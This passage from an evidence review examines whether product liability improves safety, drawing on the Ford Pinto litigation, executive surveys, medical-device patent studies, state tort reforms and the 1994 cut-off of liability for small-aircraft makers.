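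The opinion also lists what the fixes would have cost, including $2.35 for a shield between the tank and the axle housing. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have strengthened the rear, fitted a smooth axle housing and a better bumper, and added crush space, which would have kept the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Harley Copp, who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that senior managers knew of the problem and went ahead to save money. An internal report from April 1971 discussed how much Ford would save by delaying even minimal fixes.

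Because Ford was appealing against the verdict, the court had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs, so the court's account is their best case. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which relies heavily on Schwartz's article, gives some of Ford's side. Ford had first planned to put the fuel tank above the axle, but ran into difficulties with the hatchback. Tamura wrote that the Pinto had a flimsier bumper than any other American car, but a prosecution witness in a later criminal trial said the bumpers of three rival models were about the same, and all bad. However, the rival Chevrolet Vega passed rear-end crash tests that the Pinto failed.

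*Pinto Madness* estimated that the Pinto's fuel tank had caused at least 500 deaths, whereas the regulator counted 27 deaths in Pintos that caught fire after a rear-end collision. The Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars, against 7.3 for small cars generally. In 1975 its overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for cars of its size. But its death rate from rear-end fires, the danger that made it notorious, was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars between 1975 and 1980 (2.74 against 2.24). Schwartz doubted that this comparison showed much, partly because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, whose fuel tank was not at the back, and Pintos that Ford had already improved.

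The jury awarded Grimshaw $125m in punitive damages, which punish a company rather than compensate a victim. The trial judge cut them to $3.5m, and the appeals court upheld that figure in 1981. *Driven to Safety* wrongly says that the appeals court awarded $125m. A Los Angeles Times story made the same mistake, as the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2010) pointed out.

The final judgment, including compensation for both families, came to about $6.6m, or roughly $3.30 for each of two million Pintos. The jury's original award would have come to about $64 a car, and the full set of changes cost $15.30 a car. Ford could not have been sure which figure to expect, and it faced other Pinto suits as well, but a company that expected to pay only a judgment of the final size would still have left out the changes.

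The order of events shows how many pressures acted on Ford at once.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1970 | A Ford report considers how to respond to a proposed federal standard for fuel leaks in crashes |
| May 1972 | Gray and Grimshaw crash |
| 1973 | Ford adds strengthening members to the Pinto's rear |
| September 1976 | A federal rear-impact standard for fuel systems starts to apply to new cars |
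| August 1977 | *Pinto Madness* appears and the regulator opens an investigation |
| February 1978 | The jury awards Grimshaw $125m in punitive damages |
| June 1978 | Ford agrees to recall the cars, just before a critical CBS television broadcast |

*Driven to Safety* says that the litigation spurred federal requirements for fuel tanks in rear-end collisions, but the requirements were proposed before the crash and took effect before the verdict. The recall is easier to connect to the lawsuits. It covered about 1.4 million cars, which received a longer filler pipe, a new seal on the fuel cap and a plastic shield in front of the tank. It came four months after the verdict, but it also followed months of publicity, and the regulator was about to order a recall. The lawsuits contributed to that publicity, as Goldberg and Zipursky argued lawsuits can. Lawyers preparing cases against Ford gave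 information to the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, which passed it to the magazine's writer.

Indiana then prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide over the deaths of three young women in a Pinto. Law professor Richard Epstein writes that Ford had the trial moved because publicity had made a fair hearing unlikely in the original county. The jury acquitted the company in 1980.

### What managers told interviewers

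Design histories seldom record why managers acted. In 1983 George Eads and Peter Reuter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published *Designing Safer Products*, based on interviews with product safety officials at nine large manufacturers. They wrote in the summary that product liability "exerts a powerful influence" on design. Schwartz found that the text gives more weight to regulation and reputation, and suggests that liability had significantly improved the safety of design at only one of the nine companies. Because the study covered only nine firms and had no comparison group, it can report officials' reasons but can't show how often liability leads to safer designs.

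The Conference Board, a business research group, ran two larger surveys. In 1987 it questioned risk managers at 232 major corporations. In 1988 it wrote to 2,000 chief executives, of whom about 270 replied. It asked the chief executives separately about their companies' responses to liability they had already experienced and to liability they expected. The table gives the shares that Schwartz reports.

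| Response to product liability | 1987, risk managers | 1988, after actual liability | 1988, expecting liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved the safety of products | 32% | 35% | 19% |
| Redesigned products | not given | 33% | 13% |
| Improved warnings or labels | 37% | 47% | 21% |
| Changed manufacturing or operating procedures | 22% | not given | not given |
| Dropped product lines | not given | 36% | 11% |
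| Decided against new products | not given | 30% | 9% |

The 1988 response rate was about 13.5%, and chief executives with a grievance against lawsuits had more reason to reply. If none of the companies that didn't reply had improved a product, the 35% would fall to less than 5% of the companies surveyed. The opening chapter of a 1994 National Academies volume on product liability and innovation describes the 1988 sample as 500 chief executives, so the sample's size is also uncertain.

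The first survey found that liability did little harm to business, and Schwartz believes the second was done largely because companies disliked that finding. Although the second was designed to bring out the damage, a third of its respondents said they had made products safer because of lawsuits. That finding is more believable than the reported damage, but claiming to have improved safety is also flattering. In 1987 the consulting firm Egon Zehnder telephoned 101 senior executives of the largest American companies. More than half said they had spent more on safety research because of liability, and more than half said they had added safety features because of it. A fifth said they had abandoned a product.

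Dropping a product may hurt or help the public. Monsanto blamed the liability system for its decision not to sell an insulation material that could have replaced asbestos. The US Environmental Protection Agency had identified the material as a possible carcinogen, so Schwartz could not say whether the public had lost anything. None of the surveys covered whether the abandoned products were dangerous.

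The 1988 answers also suggest that the models are wrong about timing. In the models, a company weighs expected damages before it sells anything. These executives reported improving products almost twice as often after experiencing liability as when expecting it, and redesigning them two and a half times as often. In Graham's case studies, verdicts likewise sped up changes to cars already on sale. However, all these surveys covered manufacturers in general, not only car makers.

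### Whether candid records come back as evidence

Castaing (1994), *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*, gives the view of Chrysler's head of vehicle engineering in the 1994 volume published by the National Academy of Engineering. Castaing's main complaint was that engineers who fear lawsuits stop criticising their own products in writing. If an engineer proposed antilock brakes that pulsed 20 times a second instead of five and cost less, a lawyer could later show the proposal to a jury as proof that the company knew its existing brakes were inadequate. Castaing added that manufacturers delay improvements because a jury may take a change as an admission of fault, and that they avoid radical designs.

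Like Hoenig, Babcock (1994), a General Motors lawyer, complained in *Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry* that jury verdicts give engineers no rule to follow. Babcock imagined six cases over the same fuel tank, in which some plaintiffs wanted it on the left, some on the right, and some on either side. If the company won three and lost three, an engineer would still not know where to put the tank. Federal standards ran to almost 400 pages and specified in advance what a car must do, so they affected design far more than lawsuits did. Babcock described the response to lawsuits largely as legal management, such as choosing trial lawyers and deciding which cases to settle, and spending on this does not make cars safer.

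Both men had an interest in fewer lawsuits, so their claims need checking against other evidence. The *Grimshaw* trial partly supports Castaing, because the jury saw internal Ford reports on crash tests and on the savings from delaying a remedy. These reports helped show that Ford knew of a danger and postponed fixing it. In Castaing's hypothetical brake example, by contrast, an engineer proposes a better version of an acceptable part.

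The law already covered part of the complaint about improvements. Federal courts and most states do not let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault. Since 1997 the federal rule has expressly covered claims that a design was defective, though California has allowed evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases since 1974. The rule does not generally protect the documents Castaing worried about, which engineers wrote before the accident.

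Engineers were also still writing candid memos more than a decade after the Pinto verdict. *Driven to Safety* reports that Chrysler safety managers urged the company in 1994 to fit a device, costing about $9 a car, that stops drivers shifting out of park without pressing the brake, but executives rejected it. In March 2000 Ford engineers recommended recalling more than four million vehicles with faulty door handles. A committee agreed to the recall, but Ford cancelled it a few days later. Lawsuits had evidently not silenced engineers in these companies, but we can't know how many memos others decided not to write.

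There is better evidence for a narrower version of the complaint, about cost-benefit analysis. Two weeks before the *Grimshaw* case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court adopted a test for defective designs that weighs a design's benefits against its risks. *Polishing up the Pinto* cites Schwartz's view that many companies nonetheless avoid such comparisons because jurors find them offensive. W. Kip Viscusi, who wrote the Cato article, later gave people eligible for jury service descriptions of fatal car defects. They tended to award higher punitive damages when the company had done a cost-benefit analysis. A company may therefore be safer in court if it doesn't write down the comparison of risks and benefits that the legal test is based on.

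Castaing also compared countries. In 1992 Ford faced more than 1,000 product liability cases in the United States, and Ford of Europe faced one. Yet European companies such as Volvo and Mercedes had reputations as leaders in safety, which shows that car makers can build safe cars without many lawsuits at home. American lawsuits may still have affected these companies, because they also sold cars in the United States, where customers could sue them. European governments and buyers also put pressure on manufacturers.

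### Driver assistance and self-driving cars

Driver assistance shifts part of the work of avoiding a crash from the driver to the manufacturer. Roberts, Hightower and colleagues (1993) warned in *Advanced Vehicle Control Systems*, a study for the Federal Highway Administration, that liability might discourage companies from developing automatic braking, steering and speed control. The driver of such a car would have little control over it, like a passenger on a bus, so blame for a crash would more often fall on the manufacturer. Cars travelling close together at high speed could also turn one defect into a mass accident. The researchers listed possible remedies, including preemption of state lawsuits, caps on damages and a federal promise to cover companies' losses.

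Other researchers were less worried about liability. The Virginia Transportation Research Council thought serious liability problems were unlikely for many kinds of smart-road technology, but saw plausible reasons for government to intervene on collision avoidance and automated highways. *Liability and ITS* argued that fear of American courts was no reason to hold back investment.

Companies went on to sell adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping and automatic emergency braking under ordinary product liability law. In 2016 twenty car makers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on almost all new cars by 2022. The threat of lawsuits did not keep these products off the market, though it may have delayed some. Most of these systems require the driver to stay alert and ready to take over, which leaves much of the legal blame with the driver. A 2019 Cato Institute article proposed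 replacing the whole set of rules for car accidents once fully driverless cars arrive, noting that regulators attributed about 94% of crashes to driver error.

A lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, tested how far that division of blame would hold. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, reached down for a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside, killing her and badly injuring him. Their lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for and did too little to check that they were watching. Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot was on the accelerator.

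On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243m, including $200m in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The victims had neither bought nor used the car, so its customers had little reason to demand the precautions that might have saved them, as the models predict for third-party harm.

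The main documented change to Autopilot came before the verdict. In December 2023, after a two-year federal investigation of crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings to inattentive drivers. The regulator opened a second investigation in 2024 into whether the update had worked. In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autopilot's automatic steering as standard on new cars in the United States and Canada. This was five months after the verdict, but a California regulator had also just ruled that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers, and the change encouraged customers to subscribe to Tesla's more automated system.

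## Statistical studies of liability costs, research and product safety

Case histories such as Tesla's changes to Autopilot rarely separate the effect of a lawsuit from the effects of publicity and regulation. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of liability by comparing large numbers of firms, products or states. Only a handful of these studies exist, and the most detailed concern medical devices, not cars. Patients often sue device makers, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, keeps records of applications to sell new ones and of reported injuries. None of the studies measures safety spending directly.

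### Liability costs and research budgets

In the pioneering study, published in 1993, Viscusi and Moore compared what large American manufacturers paid for product liability insurance in the mid-1980s with what they spent on research, both relative to sales. Up to a point, firms with higher liability costs did more research. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised the share of sales spent on research by 15%, for example from $4 to $4.60 of every $100 in sales. At very high liability costs the relation reversed, and more liability went with less research.

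The models can explain both halves of the curve. A firm that pays for injuries gains from finding cheaper ways to prevent them, so it does more research. But if the expected damages on a product exceed what it can earn, the firm drops the product and its research. Viscusi and Moore also found that liability was linked more strongly to research on products than on manufacturing processes, which they thought fitted the growing importance of design defect claims.

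The study cannot show that liability caused the extra research, because it compared different firms instead of following the same firms through a change in their liability. Research might instead raise liability costs, since a firm that launches unfamiliar products may attract more lawsuits and pay higher premiums. Viscusi's own article for the Cato Institute reports evidence for this. Industries with rapid technological change or many patents had higher liability costs relative to sales, and industries whose firms had launched no new products had lower ones. Some products, such as drugs, also need a lot of research and can hurt people whatever the liability rules are. The downturn in research among firms with very high liability costs may also have other causes, such as an ageing product line. Viscusi accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate here.

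A change in the law gives a better test, because it alters liability in some places but not others. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) studied caps on non-economic damages, which compensate people for pain and suffering. Twenty-five states changed their rules on these caps between 1985 and 2005, nine more than once. Galasso and Luo counted the medical device patents that inventors in each state applied for, and compared periods with and without a cap.

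Patenting was about 14% lower when a cap was in force, a drop of about four patents a year in a typical state. Most of the drop came after five years. The caps had no measurable effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, so the states that adopted caps were probably not becoming less inventive in general. The drop was much larger in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, than in dentistry or optics.

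Galasso and Luo attribute the fall to doctors, not to device makers. A doctor who fears a malpractice suit has a reason to buy devices that reduce the risk of a bad outcome, such as a tool for delivering a baby whose head is wedged in the pelvis during a caesarean. A cap on damages weakens that reason, so inventors have less to gain from developing such devices. They reasoned that federal law already protected device makers from state lawsuits. The scope of that protection was unclear until 2008, however, so some of the effect may have come through the makers.

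The fall in patenting did not necessarily harm patients. A doctor worried about being sued may buy a low-risk device that does the patient little good, and demand for such devices falls when that worry goes away. The fall was entirely among patents of middling value, judged by how often later patents cited them. The caps had no significant effect on the most or least valuable patents.

### Lawsuits against a supplier

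In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its implants. Vitek was judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay damages in full, so many patients sued DuPont, which could pay and had supplied Vitek with a polymer. DuPont and similar companies had a standard policy of selling materials to implant makers while warning them that the supplier was not responsible for testing the finished implant. Around the same time, a leading maker of silicone breast implants also filed for bankruptcy, and patients sued the silicone suppliers.

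Suppliers responded by withdrawing from all kinds of implants, including those that had caused no trouble. Galasso and Luo (2022) used this as a natural experiment in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*. They compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers left.

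Patients might have lost confidence in implants in general, which would also have reduced patenting. To check this, Galasso and Luo compared American inventors with foreign ones, who sold into the same market but could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. American implant patenting still fell significantly relative to foreign inventors' patenting. FDA approvals of new implants fell too.

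The suppliers' own research did not suffer, even at DuPont. Suppose a supplier earns $500,000 a year from implant makers and $500m from everyone else. If it expects implant lawsuits to cost $2m a year, it will stop selling to implant makers and lose only a tenth of one per cent of its profits. The implant makers lose a material they may be unable to replace. Keeping DuPont liable would not have done much for safety either, because DuPont didn't design the implants and its main way to reduce its risk was to stop selling.

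In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers that take no part in designing or producing an implant. Implant patenting began a gradual recovery four or five years later. Galasso and Luo present this recovery as an illustration of the law's effect, not a precise estimate. Patenting never rose above its old path to make up for the lost years, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1bn a year or more, without subtracting the cost of the injuries those devices would have caused.

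Galasso and Luo expect the same problem wherever a large supplier sells to many small innovators who would go bankrupt if sued, and they mention artificial intelligence as a possible case. How well AI fits depends on how closely its developers resemble DuPont.

### Mass lawsuits against device makers

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied firms that patients had sued over the firms' own products. They followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. These firms were active in 2,089 of the FDA's narrow device categories, such as pulmonary valves. For every firm, category and year, they recorded whether the firm applied to sell a new device and whether it was defending mass litigation.

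The study defined mass litigation as cases that federal courts group before a single judge because they involve the same questions. It found 37 of these groups, containing 215,483 individual cases against 16 of the 45 firms. The groups affected only 28 categories, but a firm under mass litigation faced an average of 913 new cases a year in each category.

In years without litigation, a firm in one of the affected categories had about a 37% chance of applying to sell at least one new device. During litigation the chance fell to about 22%, a drop of some 40%. A typical litigation lasted seven years. Applications fell soon after it began, stayed low until it ended, and returned to their earlier level from about the second year afterward. They fell even though judges or juries found against the company in only about 8% of the litigations.

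Launches stayed low until the litigation ended, whether it was short or long, which suggests that firms were waiting for the lawsuits to finish. If they had only needed time to develop a safer replacement, applications should have recovered after a few years, whether or not the lawsuits were over. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit because, as Castaing said of the car industry, the change may look like an admission of fault. People in the device industry told Galasso and Luo that this was a real concern. The device data give Castaing's complaint much better support than it had before, although legal costs, distracted staff and uncertainty about future safety rules could also have delayed new products.

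Competitors that had not been sued also launched fewer products in the same categories. Their chance of applying in a given year fell by about six percentage points, compared with about 16 for the defendants. Launches did not fall in other categories, even closely related ones. Defendants launched slightly more products elsewhere in the same medical specialty, so the lawsuits do not seem to have drained their research budgets.

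This study also comes closest to measuring safety investment. Galasso and Luo searched the titles and abstracts of 114,000 medical patents for words such as "safe", "error" and "failure", and classed about 6.6% as safety-related. During litigation, defendants filed more patents overall in the affected fields, and the safety-related share rose by 1.7 percentage points, then returned to its earlier level when the litigation ended. The link between device categories and patent classes is imprecise, but the firms seem to have kept inventing, with more attention to safety, while they held back new products.

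The devices also appear to have become safer. The FDA collects reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Devices that a firm introduced during litigation drew roughly 60% fewer reports than those it had introduced in the same category before, and devices introduced after the litigation drew even fewer. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so lower sales could explain the drop. But the share of reports that involved death or injury also fell, by 21 percentage points for devices introduced during litigation, and lower sales alone would not change that share. It could still have fallen because doctors stopped using the devices on their sickest patients.

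These figures suggest that liability can improve safety even in an industry where a regulator already checks many products before sale, but they are not the evidence on accident rates that Polinsky and Shavell found missing.

### Hidden reports and a Supreme Court ruling

Mass litigation can coincide with changes in innovation that it didn't cause. A popular device injures more people because more people use it, and its maker may also be launching more products. Bad publicity could both bring on lawsuits and reduce demand for new devices. Galasso and Luo therefore looked for events that changed the likelihood of lawsuits for unrelated reasons, and found two in the way the government regulates devices.

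The first was a reporting scheme that kept millions of adverse events out of public view. The FDA normally puts reports in a public database, which plaintiffs' lawyers search for possible cases. In the 1990s the agency had only about 15 people reviewing thousands of reports a month. To reduce the work, it let makers of some devices send quarterly summaries instead, which never went into the database. The scheme ran from 1999 to 2019, grew from 12 categories to 102, and took in 5.8 million reports. Few people outside the agency knew about it until Kaiser Health News described it in March 2019.

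Public reports of problems made litigation more likely but hidden reports did not, so of two devices with the same number of problems, the one with more of them in the hidden database was less likely to face mass litigation. Firms that had sold devices in the original 12 categories were also much more likely to know about the hidden reporting scheme, and they later used it for other products. Galasso and Luo used these differences in reporting to isolate differences in litigation that had little to do with how dangerous a device was, and found that litigation was still associated with fewer new products.

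One objection is that the scheme hid the reports from doctors as well as lawyers. Doctors who did not know about a device's problems may have kept buying it, which could have affected the maker's plans for new products even without lawsuits.

The second event was the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Charles Riegel had sued Medtronic after one of its balloon catheters burst in his coronary artery. The FDA had reviewed the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding process, which requires scientific evidence that a device is safe and effective. The Court held that federal law preempts state lawsuits over the features of a device that the agency has reviewed in this way. Most devices reach the market by a shorter route, in which the maker shows only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers of those devices could still be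 sued.

After the 2008 ruling, the rate of litigation over fully reviewed devices fell by about three percentage points relative to high-risk devices that had taken the shorter route. Litigation over a fully reviewed device had cut the chance of a new application by 12 percentage points before the ruling, but the litigation that remained afterward had no measurable effect. Galasso and Luo suggest that the surviving cases were more often about manufacturing faults, which give a company less reason to hold back a new design.

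These two events help show that lawsuits delay new products, but not by how much. Estimates based on them put the fall in a firm's yearly chance of applying at between 109 and 353 percentage points, which is impossible because a probability cannot fall by more than 100. Galasso and Luo take these larger numbers as a sign that their 40% figure may be too low. But when they compared each device only with the same firm's most similar products in the same year, the drop was about ten percentage points instead of 16, and the evidence for it was weaker.

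### Liability and accidental deaths

Studies of accident rates are less favourable to liability. George Priest, a law professor, compared the growth of product liability litigation with death rates and with product injuries treated in hospital emergency rooms. He reported in 1988 that the extra litigation had no discernible effect. He also noted that liability insurance costs rose sharply in the mid-1980s, although products did not appear to have become more dangerous. According to the Cato Institute article, insurers in those years were paying out more in general liability claims than they collected in premiums. After dozens of state reforms between 1985 and 1987, payouts settled at about 80 cents for each dollar of premium. If a firm's liability costs can change this much while its products stay the same, they are a poor guide to which precautions it should buy.

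That mismatch is a good reason to doubt that firms receive a clear signal, but it does not show that liability had no effect on safety. Geistfeld cites critics who pointed out that injury statistics do not separate defective products from sound ones. If people grew richer and bought more ladders, injuries could rise even as each ladder became safer. Graham's study of traffic deaths measured liability by counting published court decisions on crash protection, but most cases settle before a court publishes anything. His count would have been zero even if liability were strong enough to make every company settle.

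Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, linked limits on liability to fewer deaths. They compared accidental deaths other than road deaths in states that did and did not reform their liability laws between 1981 and 2000. Deaths fell where states capped non-economic damages, demanded stronger evidence for punitive damages, or reformed product liability or the rules on interest on damages for the period before judgment. Deaths rose where states changed the rule on compensation that victims receive from other sources, such as their own insurers. They estimated that the reforms together were associated with 24,000 fewer deaths, or about 1,200 a year.

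Rubin and Shepherd explain this result by arguing that liability makes products more expensive, including products that prevent accidents. When liability costs fall, they argue, people can afford more medicines, safety equipment and medical care. People may also take more care when they expect less compensation. The study does not measure what manufacturers spent on safety.

Their earlier companion study weakens the case. In *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2006) found that the reforms of 1980 to 2000 were associated with about 7,500 more road deaths. Some individual reforms also had opposite associations in the two studies. Requiring stronger evidence for punitive damages was associated with fewer deaths off the roads but more on them, and changing the rule on compensation from other sources showed the opposite pattern. Car insurance may explain this, because it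 gives drivers different incentives. But if the direction of the association depends on which deaths a researcher counts, the total is weak evidence about the effect of liability in general.

Part of the difficulty is that "tort reform" covers very different changes. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, studied a rule that lets a victim collect all the damages from any one of several wrongdoers. If a careless contractor and a wealthy manufacturer are both partly to blame for an injury, the victim can collect everything from the manufacturer, and the contractor may pay nothing. Many states limited the rule so that each wrongdoer pays something closer to its own share, and accidental deaths fell after these reforms. Carvell and colleagues read the fall as a sign that people who used to escape payment had started to take more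 care, which would make it evidence that liability improves safety.

### State laws and national products

Rubin and Shepherd's comparison also misses some effects on product safety, as does every study of state laws, because most manufacturers, like car makers, sell the same product in every state. If many states adopt caps and a ladder manufacturer eventually spends less on safety, its ladders get worse in every state, including those without caps, so a comparison between states would not detect the change. It would still detect local effects, such as changes in how doctors and builders behave. Limits on liability could therefore be associated with fewer deaths in the states that adopt them even if liability as a whole makes products safer.

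Something similar happens with prescription drugs. Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2014), in *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, compared states that cap punitive damages with states that do not. In drug cases, manufacturers bear almost all of these damages. A patient seeking them often pursues the doctor less aggressively, because the doctor's testimony against the drug company can be valuable. Doctors therefore face a lower risk of lawsuits in states where manufacturers face a higher one.

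In states without caps on punitive damages, doctors wrote 2.3% more prescriptions per visit. The gap was 7.4% in states where doctors and manufacturers shared liability. Where a separate cap already protected doctors, prescriptions were 5.2% lower. However, Helland and colleagues also say that manufacturers' liability did not affect prescribing in those states, so the lower figure may reflect other differences between them. Heavier liability for the manufacturer was therefore associated with more use of the risky product. One state's law gave the manufacturer little reason to change its behaviour nationwide, and the local doctor had less to fear.

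More prescriptions may be good or bad for patients, and Helland and colleagues did not measure injuries. Still, their result suggests that a liability rule should not be judged by its effect on the targeted firm alone. Extra liability for one party can make another less careful, just as a cap on doctors' liability reduced demand for safer devices.

### How the findings fit together

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different things.

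| Study | What varied | Outcome | What the outcome captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Moore | Liability costs across manufacturers | Research spending | Innovation, whether or not it concerned safety |
| Galasso and Luo, damage caps | Doctors' liability | Device patents | Innovation |
| Galasso and Luo, implants | Suppliers' liability | Implant patents and approvals | Innovation |
| Galasso and Luo, device makers | Mass litigation | New devices | Innovation |
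| | | Safety-related patents | Safety investment, indirectly |
| | | Adverse events | Harm, without data on use |
| Priest | Amount of litigation over time | Deaths and injuries | Accidents from all causes |
| Rubin and Shepherd | State limits on lawsuits | Accidental deaths | Accidents from all causes |
| Helland and colleagues | Manufacturers' liability by state | Prescriptions | Use of a risky product |

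Timing explains the sharpest apparent conflict in these studies, between the extra research that Viscusi and Moore found and the new products that device makers delayed. A firm that expects lawsuits can reduce its future liability costs by finding a safer design. Once it is sued over an existing design, releasing a new one may help the plaintiffs. The threat of liability can therefore encourage new products while an actual lawsuit delays them. The delay may also strengthen the threat, since the prospect of losing seven years of new products in a market gives a firm a strong reason to avoid being sued there.

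In an event study of 29 product liability lawsuits, Viscusi and Joni Hersch measured how each firm's share price moved, relative to similar firms, when news of the lawsuit broke. Prices fell after awards and after newspaper reports of pending cases. Geistfeld notes that the loss in share value was larger than the cost of the liability itself, probably because investors expected the firm's reputation to suffer. A lawsuit can thus hurt a firm through its customers as well as through the courts, which makes Polinsky and Shavell's distinction between those two pressures less clear.

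The implant suppliers belong at the far end of the upside-down U because their liability was large relative to what they earned from the product. DuPont, for example, earned very little from implants. Several vaccine makers likewise left the market in the 1970s and 1980s because they could not earn enough from vaccines to cover their potential liability. The device makers in the 2024 study had more to gain from staying, and they did not abandon the categories in which patients had sued them.

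There is much less evidence on what happens to safety when a whole national industry is freed from liability. *Riegel* gave this protection to makers of one class of medical devices, but Galasso and Luo used the ruling to study new products and did not test whether the protected devices became more dangerous. Congress had made a similar change for small aircraft in 1994, and the government investigates each accident in that industry.

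## Small aircraft: what happened when makers' liability was cut off in 1994

In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was more than 18 years old. Like the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling on medical devices, this freed makers from a large group of claims. Because the cut-off was a fixed age, two planes of the same design could fall on different sides of it, which makes the effect easier to measure. The best study of the change is about how careful owners and pilots were. There is much less evidence on what makers spent on safety.

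### Lawsuits over old planes

The law concerned general aviation, which covers civil flying outside the airlines, from flying lessons and crop-dusting to company jets. Most of its aircraft are single-engine propeller planes, and they last for decades. The three main American makers, Cessna, Beech and Piper, had been in business since the 1920s and 1930s, and pilots still flew thousands of planes built in the 1930s and 1940s. Federal law set no time limit on suits, so a maker could face one over almost any plane it had ever sold. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) mentions a suit against Cessna over a 47-year-old plane.

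The industry's liability costs rose from $24m in 1978 to more than $200m in 1992. Yearly shipments of new aircraft fell from 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO. In 1987 Piper had sales of $75m and paid $30m for an insurance policy that left it to cover the first $25m of claims, according to Sontag's *Indirect Effects of Product Liability on a Corporation* (1994). Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 but was still defending about 200 lawsuits in 1993. Sontag's own company, which made aircraft ignition systems, was also a target of lawsuits.

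Makers argued that most of these suits had little to do with their designs. Beech reviewed 203 crashes that federal investigators had examined, and found that the investigators had blamed none of them on design or manufacture. The accidents still cost Beech an average of $530,000 each.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act became law in August 1994. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not on scheduled passenger flights, and it bars suits against the maker over accidents that happen more than 18 years after the plane was delivered. A new part starts its own 18-year period, so the maker of a recently fitted fuel pump can be sued even if the plane dates from 1960. AVweb's *GARA* explains that a federal appeals court later treated the flight manual as part of the aircraft, so a revised manual can also start a new period. The Act's limit does not apply to claims by people who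 were not aboard, claims by patients on emergency flights, claims under written warranties, or cases where the maker hid required safety information from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Lawsuits soon became less common. Cessna's general counsel estimated in 1997 that new suits were being filed at less than half the earlier rate. Rodriguez, citing GAO, reports that one maker's caseload fell from about 900 in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

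### Planes on either side of the cut-off

Compensation can make users less careful, which economists call moral hazard. This effect is hard to measure because a change in liability usually affects the maker's care as well. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, saw that the 1994 Act separated the two effects. A plane that turns 18 has the same wings, engine mounts and seats as the day before, but its owner can no longer sue the maker over them.

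Helland and Tabarrok linked the FAA's register of aircraft to accident records for 1982 to 2003 to see whether each plane had an accident in each year. About two-thirds of the fleet was already over 18 years old when the Act passed, so makers' liability for those planes ended at once. Helland and Tabarrok compared the change in accidents among these older planes with the change among younger ones, whose makers were still liable. They also allowed for each plane's model, age and year of manufacture, and for the general improvement in flying safety. Accidents among the older planes fell by an extra 11%, from about 7.4 a year for every 1,000 planes to about 6.6.

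This comparison sets planes from the 1930s against planes from the 1970s, and other events around 1994 could also affect its result. Helland and Tabarrok therefore ran a second comparison, using only the years after the Act and only models with some planes that turned 18 between 1995 and 2003. These planes came from the same technological era, but their makers' liability ended in different years. The estimated fall was almost the same as in the first comparison.

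| Comparison | Estimated change in a plane's yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Planes over 18 against younger planes, before and after the Act | 11.2% lower |
| Planes passing 18 after the Act | 11.6% lower |
| Planes aged 19 against planes aged 17, before and after the Act | About 15% lower, but not statistically significant |
| Check: the same method with an imaginary law passed in 1987 | Slightly higher, not statistically significant |

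Helland and Tabarrok (2012) later published the study in a journal under the same title. The final estimate was a fall of about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

The check with the imaginary law makes it unlikely that planes simply become safer at 18. But the estimates count accidents per plane, not per hour flown, so the rate would fall if owners flew less, even if flying was no safer. It is also unclear which kinds of accident became less common. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents did. These were just 12% of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to produce an 11% fall, which Helland and Tabarrok thought was too large to believe. They also estimated that the Act would have saved about 58 lives a year, but this assumes that deaths fell in proportion to accidents, which doesn't fit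 the finding that only minor accidents fell. In Tabarrok's account of the published version, major accidents without a mechanical failure fell too.

### What owners and pilots changed

Because pilots already risk their own lives in a crash, Helland and Tabarrok did not expect a large change in serious accidents. They looked instead at how much people flew, when they flew and which precautions they took.

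After the Act, the share of planes in active use fell by about 5% in models whose makers were no longer liable, which suggests that owners retired old planes sooner. Average hours flown also seemed to fall, but the evidence was weak. Night flying, normally about 13% of hours, fell by an estimated two-thirds. This estimate is probably too high. It comes from a survey that reported averages for whole models and covered only two years after the Act. Such a large drop should also have shown up clearly in the serious accidents, because accidents at night are almost twice as likely to kill someone as accidents by day.

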